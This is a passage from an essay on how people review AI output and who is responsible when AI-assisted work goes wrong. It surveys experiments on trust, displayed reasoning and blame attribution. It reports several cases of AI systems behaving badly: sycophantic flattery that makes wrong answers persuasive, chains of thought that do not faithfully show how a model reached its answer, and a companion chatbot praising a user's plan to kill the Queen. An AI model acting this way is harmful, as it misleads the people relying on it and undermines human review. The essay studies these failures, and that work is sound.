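Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, deliberately created a similar situation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of their answers with a language model, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to test how much that record mattered.

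When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as a model proved itself. Flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with success, which is a reason to expect sycophancy to weaken review as well as inflate the original claim.

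The questions were chosen to be confusing, so the experiments probably understate how well people judge claims in their own field. Participants who were already very confident of an answer were harder to persuade of a falsehood than of a truth. But the feedback that helped participants is often missing at work. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and someone who reads an AI's summary of a study may never find out that the summary left out the doses.

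This failure differs from automation bias, although both end with a person approving a wrong answer. More diligence would have helped some of the people who gave up a correct answer to a puzzle, but it would have done little for someone whose only source was the model.

### Reasoning on display

Showing reviewers a model's reasoning might help them find a faulty step, but it may also mislead them. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer, and products often display it or a summary. The displayed steps are not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, and people may be reassured simply because there are steps.

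In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue against displayed reasoning because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model look like a thinker to which people could reasonably leave a judgement. On their account, whether people do so depends on whether they also believe the model knows better than they do. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they state explicitly that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference.

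An experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, did find a small increase. Acting as hiring managers, 752 people predicted whether each of 40 candidates should get the job, and were paid for every correct decision. They decided once on their own and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

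In this second half, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw short reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw long reasoning. So the reasoning made people slightly more willing to follow an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points when no reasoning was shown, but by only 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 with long. Part of that difference may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning had modestly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants.

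Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw different things alongside the answers.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
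|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, the full chain of thought helped people recognise right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and its effect on wrong ones was about four judgements in a hundred. People's ratings of the reasoning are better evidence for the paper's concern. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but their judgements were right only 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found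 it unhelpful.

Readers who miss an error in a model's reasoning seem to keep trusting the model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), those who missed a planted error trusted the model almost as much as those who read sound reasoning.

Displayed reasoning can help experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who got step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and in 75% when it did not, a difference of one case in the 20. The better advice is unlikely to explain the whole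 advantage, though the estimate is imprecise.

Displayed reasoning seems to help mainly people who already know enough to spot its mistakes. The radiologists had an average of nearly 14 years' experience and could compare each step with what they saw on the scan. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

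### Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy

Reviewers have limited time, so they tend to check what they doubt. This works if their confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the claims they are 80% sure of are true about 80% of the time. Suppose a reviewer looks up any claim they are less than 80% sure of. If a fluent answer raises their confidence in a false claim from 60% to 85%, they won't look it up, even though they have the knowledge and diligence to find the mistake.

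In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) studied how the match between people's confidence and accuracy changes when they hand over parts of a task (cognitive offloading). Participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people without any support. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, whereas those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. Either could weaken a review, because an overconfident reviewer sees no reason to check, and an underconfident one may notice a problem but assume that the machine is right.

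A more extreme test, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked, so relying on it could not be a sensible shortcut. Without AI, participants answered 27% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know on 44%. With AI, they answered 9% correctly and said they didn't know on 3%. Paying people for accuracy raised these figures only to 16% and 8%. The choice of model makes these numbers a poor guide to everyday use, but the fall in "I don't know" answers is worrying for anyone concerned with overclaims. "I don't know" is often the correct response to weak evidence, and that is easy to forget when an AI always gives an answer.

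People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants, which found that people used AI for simple tasks more often than they thought and overestimated the time it saved them. The studies did not measure missed errors, but they suggest that a reviewer's sincere account of how much of the work they did themselves may still be wrong.

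### Two reviewers who each do less

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. To match that reviewer, each of the two has to catch at least 1 − √0.2, or about 55%, and more if they tend to miss the same errors.

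Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students in blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. The students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as much when they believed five others were.

A second reviewer would still help after a drop of that size. If two reviewers who would each catch 80% of errors alone fell to 82% of that level, each would catch about 66%, and together they would catch about 88%. Two reviewers would catch fewer errors than one working alone only if they relaxed much more than the students did. That can happen when each person believes the other is doing the job. In Lacey v. State Farm, three lawyers each left the citation check to someone else, so having three of them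 did not help.

Checking a machine may be another such case. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews in simulated flights where an automated aid sometimes failed. They reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that a second crew member did not reduce errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure, because guards may leave the work to one another and managers who count on the backup may take greater risks.

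In these studies the other checkers were people. Someone who knows that an AI has already screened a document could relax in the same way. Gonzalez and colleagues name "diffusion of responsibility" among the risks of human–AI teams but do not measure it.

### When the combination does better

Together, people and AI do sometimes outperform either alone, which researchers call complementarity. In the bird picture example, the AI misclassified 27% of the pictures and adding people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. They could do this because they were already good at the task.

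A reviewer who is no better than the AI on average can still contribute if they have information that the AI lacks. In the hiring experiment, giving participants a personality rating that the AI didn't have raised accuracy by at least 15 points in every group, and participants agreed with the AI less often. Displaying the AI's reasoning reduced this benefit, but most of it remained.

How the human and AI judgements are combined also matters. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found that team performance consistently improved when each judgement was weighted by confidence. With this method, nobody has to decide whether to defer to the AI, which avoids one opportunity for automation bias. But people's confidence must be a reasonable guide to their accuracy, and the method is likely to work best if they record their confidence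 before they see the AI's answer.

Help with a specific part of a task may also be more useful than a finished answer. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes earlier work on fact-checking, where showing people a model's output was often ineffective but more targeted assistance produced complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI each had their own part of the task. Across the three, the combination did slightly better, but the gain could be due to chance.

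Human–AI teams have a mixed record at checking whether published research holds up, a task similar to checking for overclaims. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well the three kinds of teams assessed whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, so the people contributed something, but they did no better than human-only teams.

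As models improve, fewer reviewers will be better than the AI at the task as a whole. A reviewer's value will then depend more on knowing things the model doesn't, as Thomas Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website.

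## Can an error be divided between the person and the AI?

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler describes two ways a person and a chatbot can arrive at a false belief together. In some of these "distributed delusions", the AI introduces the error, while in others the user introduces it and the AI sustains it.

Osler imagines an error that starts with the AI. A man called Otto relies on a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. One day its list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and Otto searches Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. If the chatbot also showed him an AI-generated picture of himself there, he might come to remember visiting it.

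The error in Jaswant Singh Chail's case originated with him. On Christmas Day 2021 he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had psychosis and believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the Star Wars films. In the month before, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained.

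In both cases Osler assigns the delusion to the process that spans the person and the chatbot. It isn't obvious what this adds, since she has already said where each error started. The more interesting reading is that the exchange sustained the error and made it grow. People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Sarai's affirmation may have helped Chail to act on his. This causal claim could be false, because Chail might have gone to Windsor that December anyway, and there is no way to test it.

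Osler accepts that some readers will reject distributed cognition, but thinks they can still learn from watching how an error develops over a long exchange. They can also ask what caused the error without taking a view on where minds end.

### Replacing one part at a time

Investigators can test a causal claim of this sort if the error turns up often enough to count. They run the same task many times and change one thing at a time:

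1. Replace the user with one who checks claims against outside evidence, and keep the AI.
2. Bring back the original user, and replace the AI with one whose answers don't depend on the user's opinion.
3. Bring back both originals and change only how they interact. For example, the user might ask questions without giving a view, or start a fresh conversation for each check.

If overclaims become rare only when the AI is replaced, the AI is the cause to examine. If they become rare only when the user is replaced, the user is. If either replacement is enough, the error needed both of them. If overclaims become rare when the original AI and user stay but work together differently, the way they had been working together was also a cause. If none of these changes helps, the problem probably lies in something they share. For example, replacing a pilot would not help if the new pilot copied the same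 wrong speed card that was already on display.

Few studies vary both the AI and the person. The rule-discovery experiment with the numbers 2-4-6 varied only the AI. Glickman and Sharot came closer in their study of sad and happy faces. The bias shrank when they replaced the network with people, and also when they presented the network's answers as a human's, so both the network and people's beliefs about it affected the bias.

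Allan Brooks's case was a rough version of the test. Swapping in other models partway through his conversation changed little, whereas asking Gemini a neutral question changed the answer. This is weak evidence that the conversation mattered more than the choice of model, because Brooks changed the model, the wording and the history all at once.

The answer also depends on which user or AI is substituted for the original. A chatbot that contradicted everything would reduce overclaims, but that wouldn't show that the original chatbot was unusually agreeable. The sensible comparison is with an ordinary competent user or AI, and somebody has to decide what counts as ordinary. Investigators must also compare groups of similar people, because someone who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. These comparisons show how often a change prevents an error, but usually not whether it would have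 prevented a particular one.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) approaches the same problem with structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on the others. An analyst can change one variable, such as the AI's advice, and work out what would have followed, though the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the equations.

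### An example with numbers

Suppose a company counts the overclaims in reports that its staff write with an AI. The figures are invented.

| | Neutral AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| User who checks | 2% | 10% |
| User who doesn't check | 10% | 50% |

With a checking user and a neutral AI, 2% of reports contain an overclaim. A user who doesn't check adds 8 percentage points, and so does a sycophantic AI. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both faults would be 2 + 8 + 8 = 18%. The actual rate is 50%, so the interaction effect, the part that appears only when both faults occur together, is

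50 − 18 = 32 points

Two percentage points of the 50% error rate would be there without either fault. Of the other 48, eight clearly come from the user's fault and eight from the AI's, but the remaining 32 arise only when both faults are present.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such problems in 1953. A participant's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. Here, "joining" means bringing one's fault into a system that had none. If the user joins first, the rate rises from 2% to 10%, a contribution of 8 points. If the user joins after the AI, it rises from 10% to 50%, a contribution of 40. The user's Shapley value is therefore

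(8 + 40) / 2 = 24 points

The AI's is also 24, and the two add up to the 48 points that needed dividing.

Researchers already use the rule on groups of AI agents. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) averages over the same two orders to divide a reward between two agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) divides a whole system's score in this way, and can give a negative share to an agent that makes the result worse. Analysts generally get the figures by altering the system, running it again and comparing the results, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. Because each participant either has a fault or doesn't, every added participant doubles the number of combinations to compare, from four with two participants to 1,024 with ten.

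With two participants, the Shapley value always splits the interaction equally, so in the example each side gets its own 8 points plus half of the 32. The equal split is a convention. Nothing in the company's data shows that 16 of those points came from the user, since all 32 disappear if either fault is removed.

The convention is easy to miss here because the two faults are equally bad. If the user's fault alone instead raised the rate to 20%, with the other figures unchanged, the interaction would be 50 − 20 − 10 + 2 = 22 points, and the Shapley values would be 18 + 11 = 29 for the user and 8 + 11 = 19 for the AI. Another reasonable rule would divide the 48 points in proportion to the effect of each fault alone, 18 to 8, giving the user about 33 points and the AI about 15. Both rules use the same facts, and no further experiment would show which is right.

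The shares are also a poor guide to how much a repair would help. In the original example, correcting either party alone lowers the rate from 50% to 10%, a fall of 40 points, which is far more than that party's share of 24. Correcting the other party as well lowers it by only another 8 points. A company that wants fewer overclaims should therefore look at the four rates in the table and the cost of each repair.

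### Tracing failures among AI agents

Software is easier to rerun than people, and developers have a practical reason to trace its errors. Many systems now consist of several AI agents, which are language models that pass work to one another and have separate roles, such as searching, writing code and checking. When the final answer is wrong, a developer wants to know which agent went wrong and at what step. Research on automated failure attribution tries to build programs that identify both.

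The Who&When benchmark of 2025 was the first standard test. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. This definition applies the idea behind the replacement test to a single run. When either of two corrections would have worked, it assigns the whole error to the earlier step.

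In a successor called TraceElephant, the decisive step is instead the earliest point at which failure became inevitable (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026). If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to catch such inventions, the system can still recover, so the decisive step is the one where the later agent misses the error.

Suppose an AI invents a court case and a lawyer whose job is to check the citations lets it through. The Who&When rule assigns the error to the AI, while the TraceElephant rule assigns it to the lawyer, although the facts are the same under both. Applying the TraceElephant rule also requires knowing whose job it was to check, so it depends on duties as well as causes. If checking was nobody's job, as with an unowned error, the rule can't assign the error to a missed check.

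*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent attribution methods on these benchmarks. The best scores, which often come from different methods, are as follows.

| Benchmark | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, systems designed by hand | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, systems assembled automatically | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% | 38.4% |
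| Who&When Pro | 69.4% | 72.4% |

Identifying which agent made an error is easier than identifying the step where it occurred, except on *Who&When Pro*. Unlike the other benchmarks, *Who&When Pro* produced its 12,326 failures by replaying the opening of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The responsible agent and step are therefore known for certain, but injected errors may be unusually easy to spot.

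The gap is even wider for a method that learns from each benchmark's own labels and ranks steps by their words and fragments of words. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RecordRoute* that this method found the exact step for 90.9% of the injected errors in Who&When Pro, but for only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain how such a program could score well without tracing any cause. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Language models trained on those labels also scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a simple classifier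 that read one turn at a time scored 65.7% on injected errors, compared with 48.1% for the older model GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural errors, compared with GPT-4.1's 54.5%. Scores on natural failures are the better guide to how well these tools would work in a real investigation.

Low scores don't always mean that a tool is wrong, because experts also disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 runs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's illustration, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they locate the failure at different steps. The researchers conclude that a failure can have several valid attributions, and that benchmarks that accept only one answer make language models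 look worse at the task than they are.

Missing information also makes it harder to divide an error. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs each agent had received, the share of steps their main method identified fell from 30% to 19%. An ordinary chat transcript has a similar gap, since it shows what the person typed but not what else they had read or whether they checked anything.

### Running it again

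Most attribution tools use the record of a failed run to estimate what would have happened if part of it had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They propose that investigators restore the system to the relevant moment, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the system continue.

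In one experiment, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues changed only the apparent source of a model's wrong claims. They took the claims from the model's own reasoning and presented them verbatim as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own reasoning.

Rerunning a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. With matching random seeds, the restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved file had left out the system's place in its sequence of random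 numbers, and once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

Rerunning the system has so far only modestly improved accuracy in locating errors. In the TraceElephant tests, a method that could rerun the system to test possible causes identified the right step in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% for a similar method that used only the record. Accuracy in identifying the right agent improved by less than one percentage point.

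Researchers still usually judge the source of an error in a conversation between a person and an AI by reading the transcript. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses about 250,000 conversations with Claude, roughly half of which contain some friction or misunderstanding. Its labels for the source of these problems include the user's vague request, the AI's invention and "mutual misalignment". The last label allows for a shared cause, but it records a reader's impression, and nobody reran the conversations with a different user or model.

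Such a method also starts from visible friction, so it would tend to miss an overclaim that both parties accept. That kind of error belongs in a separate category in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which covers conversations where the AI's output was wrong and the user did not react, and perhaps even thanked it.

### Two ordinary faults?

Papers in this literature often claim that a whole system went wrong. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review work in fields from journalism to defence and attribute many failures to interacting social and technical factors rather than isolated technical defects. They propose a model of how the risks increase one another and leave testing it to future research.

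A sceptic might say that "the system did it" only redescribes two ordinary faults, in that the AI flattered and the user didn't check. The invented company's figures fit this objection perfectly. Suppose that a neutral AI puts an overclaim in 10% of its drafts and a sycophantic one in 50%. A user who checks lets one overclaim in five through, and a user who doesn't check lets them all through. Multiplying gives the whole table:

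- neutral AI, checking user: 10% × 1/5 = 2%
- neutral AI, non-checking user: 10% × 1 = 10%
- sycophantic AI, checking user: 50% × 1/5 = 10%
- sycophantic AI, non-checking user: 50% × 1 = 50%

In this version, neither party influences the other. Each fault makes overclaims five times as common, whatever the other party does, so a bad draft and a careless reader together produce the interaction of 32 points. A large interaction effect therefore does not prove that anything happened between the person and the AI beyond a handover.

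Errors can be only partly divided between the user and the AI. Out of every 50 overclaims that get through when both faults are present, 2 would have got through even without either fault. Correcting only the user would have stopped 8 that correcting only the AI would not, and the reverse is true of another 8. Either correction would have stopped the remaining 32, so the best causal answer is to attribute those to both.

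The sceptic is right when separate measurements of the AI's drafts and the user's checking predict how often the pair will overclaim. It is then more useful to name the two faults than to blame the system as a whole. Xu and Gao illustrate this with Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. A program that always labelled every agent faulty scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost level with GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But it identified exactly the right agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

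The objection fails when testing each party separately misses the problem. Suppose the AI overclaims in 10% of drafts when testers ask it neutral questions, and the user catches half the overclaims in a set of drafts prepared in advance. Together they should let overclaims through in about 5% of drafts. If the real figure is 30%, they must behave differently when they work together. Perhaps the user's confident wording makes the AI overclaim more, and the AI's agreement makes the user check less. One can still describe each of these as a weakness of one party, and for sycophancy that is fair. But the company could have tested each separately, found little wrong with either, and learned of the problem only by studying them together.

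The description also succeeds when it identifies something to change other than a fault in either party's work. In Lacey v. State Farm, a more suspicious lawyer at any of several points would have prevented the false citations, so the sceptic can list several ordinary faults. But the handover between the firms was also a cause, since the same lawyers found the remaining errors once someone had the job of checking every citation. By then, though, they had good reason to expect some.

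## Who is morally responsible when no one person's fault explains the error?

Suppose a researcher tests an exercise programme for back pain on 200 adults under 65. After eight weeks, the participants have less pain and none has been injured. The researcher writes a long abstract that says all this, and a language model cuts it to the journal's limit of 150 words. The short version calls the programme "safe and effective for adults with back pain". The researcher checks every figure in it against the data. A co-author, who ran the statistics but had no part in recruiting patients, checks that the conclusion follows from the analysis. Neither finds an error, and the paper is published. Clinics then give the programme to people in their eighties, and several of them hurt themselves.

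Assume everyone took reasonable care. The instructions to the model were sensible, and both authors did what careful people in their field usually do. Nobody had the job of comparing the short abstract with the list of patients. If the authors were careless to miss the lost age limit, as a strict reader may think, then the error is ordinary negligence and the question of this section doesn't arise.

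### What blame requires

Philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can have it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. Many accounts of blame still share the conditions that Porter and colleagues use: control, knowledge of the possible consequences, and the breach of a standard.

Each condition is only partly met here. Either author could have stopped the sentence by objecting to it, but neither wrote it. The researcher knew the patients' ages but read the short abstract for its figures, while the co-author read it for its meaning but didn't know the ages. Between them they knew enough to see the mistake, but neither had all of that knowledge in mind at once. They met the usual standard, though perhaps careful authors should by now compare an AI's edits with the original line by line.

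### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, discusses the same difficulty in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which Thompson calls the problem of many hands. Two common answers are to hold either whoever is in charge or the whole group responsible. Thompson rejects both as distortions of what responsibility means.

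Thompson would instead judge each person by a causal test (whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome) and a volitional test (whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion). People can offer excuses under either test, such as "it would have happened without me" or "I didn't know", and we can accept or reject these for each person separately.

Thompson's tests work well when someone in the group is at fault. In Lacey v. State Farm, Trent Copeland knew that part of the outline came from AI tools and passed it on without saying so. The tests identify that omission even though three lawyers at two firms contributed to the brief. But in the back-pain case, they identify two people who helped cause the overclaim and who both have a decent excuse.

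The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay. It described four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisit these barriers. All four could appear here. The authors might say that models always drop things, or that the model did it, and the developer might reply that users agreed to check the output. These barriers help people avoid responsibility, but those people are still responsible.

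### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes the stronger claim that with some machines, no one is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the operator should expect. An operator who follows it takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility comes with control. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

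Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory can create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody had enough control to be held responsible for it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stuck waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control, and unrealistic to expect society to do without such machines.

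The argument is weakest in a footnote, where Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be able to predict statistically how often its lifts will perform well, but dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee against errors. Yet people blame a drunk driver who couldn't have known which pedestrian they would hit, because the driver knew the kind of risk they were taking. In 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee showed that many models broaden medical conclusions when they summarise. An author who asks a model to shorten an abstract can foresee that kind of error, even if they don't foresee that the model will drop the age limit.

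People also have more control in the back-pain case than in the lift case, because somebody can read a chatbot's output before it has any effect. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and points out that requiring an expert to check it would defeat its purpose. In the back-pain case, however, both authors were available and able to read the chatbot's output.

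Some critics say the gap is an illusion, because people chose to build the system, release it and rely on it. Killoran and Park (2026) make roughly this argument in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. They point out that investigators can rarely trace every cause in aviation or pharmaceuticals either, yet the people who made decisions about design, deployment and governance still bear responsibility.

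This reply at least identifies which decisions to examine. The developer released a model that tends to drop limits, and the researcher used it on a medical abstract. But reasonable decisions can turn out badly, so if these were reasonable, the critics still have to explain what the developer and the researcher did wrong.

Others accept the gap but don't think it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) report in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took proper precautions. On their view, society can accept this if the risk, both overall and to each person, is as low as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes a settled standard of reasonable care. Bridges have such a standard, but people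 disagree about whether AI can have one. The standard is also unsettled for the two authors in the earlier case, whose "reasonable care" may look less reasonable as more people learn what models do to abstracts.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias described only one gap out of at least four.

| Gap | What is missing | In the back-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Both authors met the usual standard |
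| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why they acted as they did | The authors can't say why the age limit went and other words stayed |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Arises only if, say, a health agency relied on the abstract and can't explain its advice |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Neither author thought of the abstract's scope as theirs to check |

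The first three gaps concern what has already happened, while active responsibility concerns what people ought to bring about or prevent. All of the gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before AI did, though AI makes the process harder to understand and involves more people. Such gaps matter partly because people who can always find a legitimate excuse have less incentive to prevent the next accident.

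### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, drops the requirement of fault. People and programs can together cause harm even when each does something harmless in itself. Floridi proposes that everyone who helped cause the harm is then fully responsible by default, whatever they knew or intended. He models this on back propagation, which uses an error in a neural network's output to adjust the connections that produced it. In the social version, people trace the harm back to everyone involved, correct what they can, and repeat until the result is acceptable. Anyone who can show that they played no part is excused.

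Floridi uses two Dutch cases to show when to keep the default and when to override it. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined two others, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. On one river, three boats could moor abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the others.

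The two authors are more like the cyclists, since either could have compared the short abstract with the long one. The model is harder to classify. Floridi requires only that an agent has some autonomy, interacts with others and can learn to change its behaviour, and he allows that some artificial agents qualify. But a model that has dropped one age limit may well drop another unless the developer retrains it or the user changes the instructions. If the aim is to improve the next result, it makes more sense to direct the correction at the developer and the user.

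Floridi's proposal can seem unfair to people who did nothing wrong. He partly agrees, and calls some such cases tragic. For the rest, he answers that everyone should know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists should, and that the rule is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. That doesn't help the authors much if nobody told them the rule. Floridi also admits that the rule could make people too cautious or drive them out of the network. The proposal is easy to accept if "responsible" means having to help put things right, but much harder if it means deserving blame, and Floridi's text allows both readings.

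Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), separates responsibility from blame. The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every proper precaution runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of them to say that the accident had nothing to do with them. The child's family can ask for an account of what happened, and the driver owes them one, even if it is only "I did my best, and it was beyond my control".

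Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Other philosophers reject this, including David Shoemaker. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Kiener accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family.

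The back-pain paper's two authors both meet Kiener's test, because they helped produce the abstract and authors are obliged not to mislead readers. One author's answerability doesn't reduce the other's. Kiener borrows this point from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says responsibility isn't like a pie, where more people means smaller slices. How much someone contributed to the error may affect how strong their duty to explain is, or whom the patients should approach first, but even a small contributor has to answer.

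On this view, many people are responsible for the error, probably including the model's engineers and testers and perhaps the journal's editor. The worry is then that so many people are answerable that, in practice, none of them will answer for it. Floridi warns that "distributed" responsibility too often becomes "diffused". Kiener describes a dilemma in which holding everyone to account is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary.

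Kiener proposes that somebody take responsibility voluntarily, an idea the philosopher David Enoch has also defended. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that the answerability was there already, and that volunteers merely give others permission to hold them to it. So the researcher could write to the clinics, "This was my paper, so ask me." But if each author waits for the other to volunteer, the patients still get no answer, so it would be safer for the authors to agree before publication on who will deal with any problems.

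### Can the group itself be responsible?

If no individual is to blame, perhaps the group is. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, argues that some organised groups are responsible in their own right and not merely through their members. Like a person, a group has to meet three conditions:

- It is an agent that can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them.
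- It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- It has enough freedom and control to choose.

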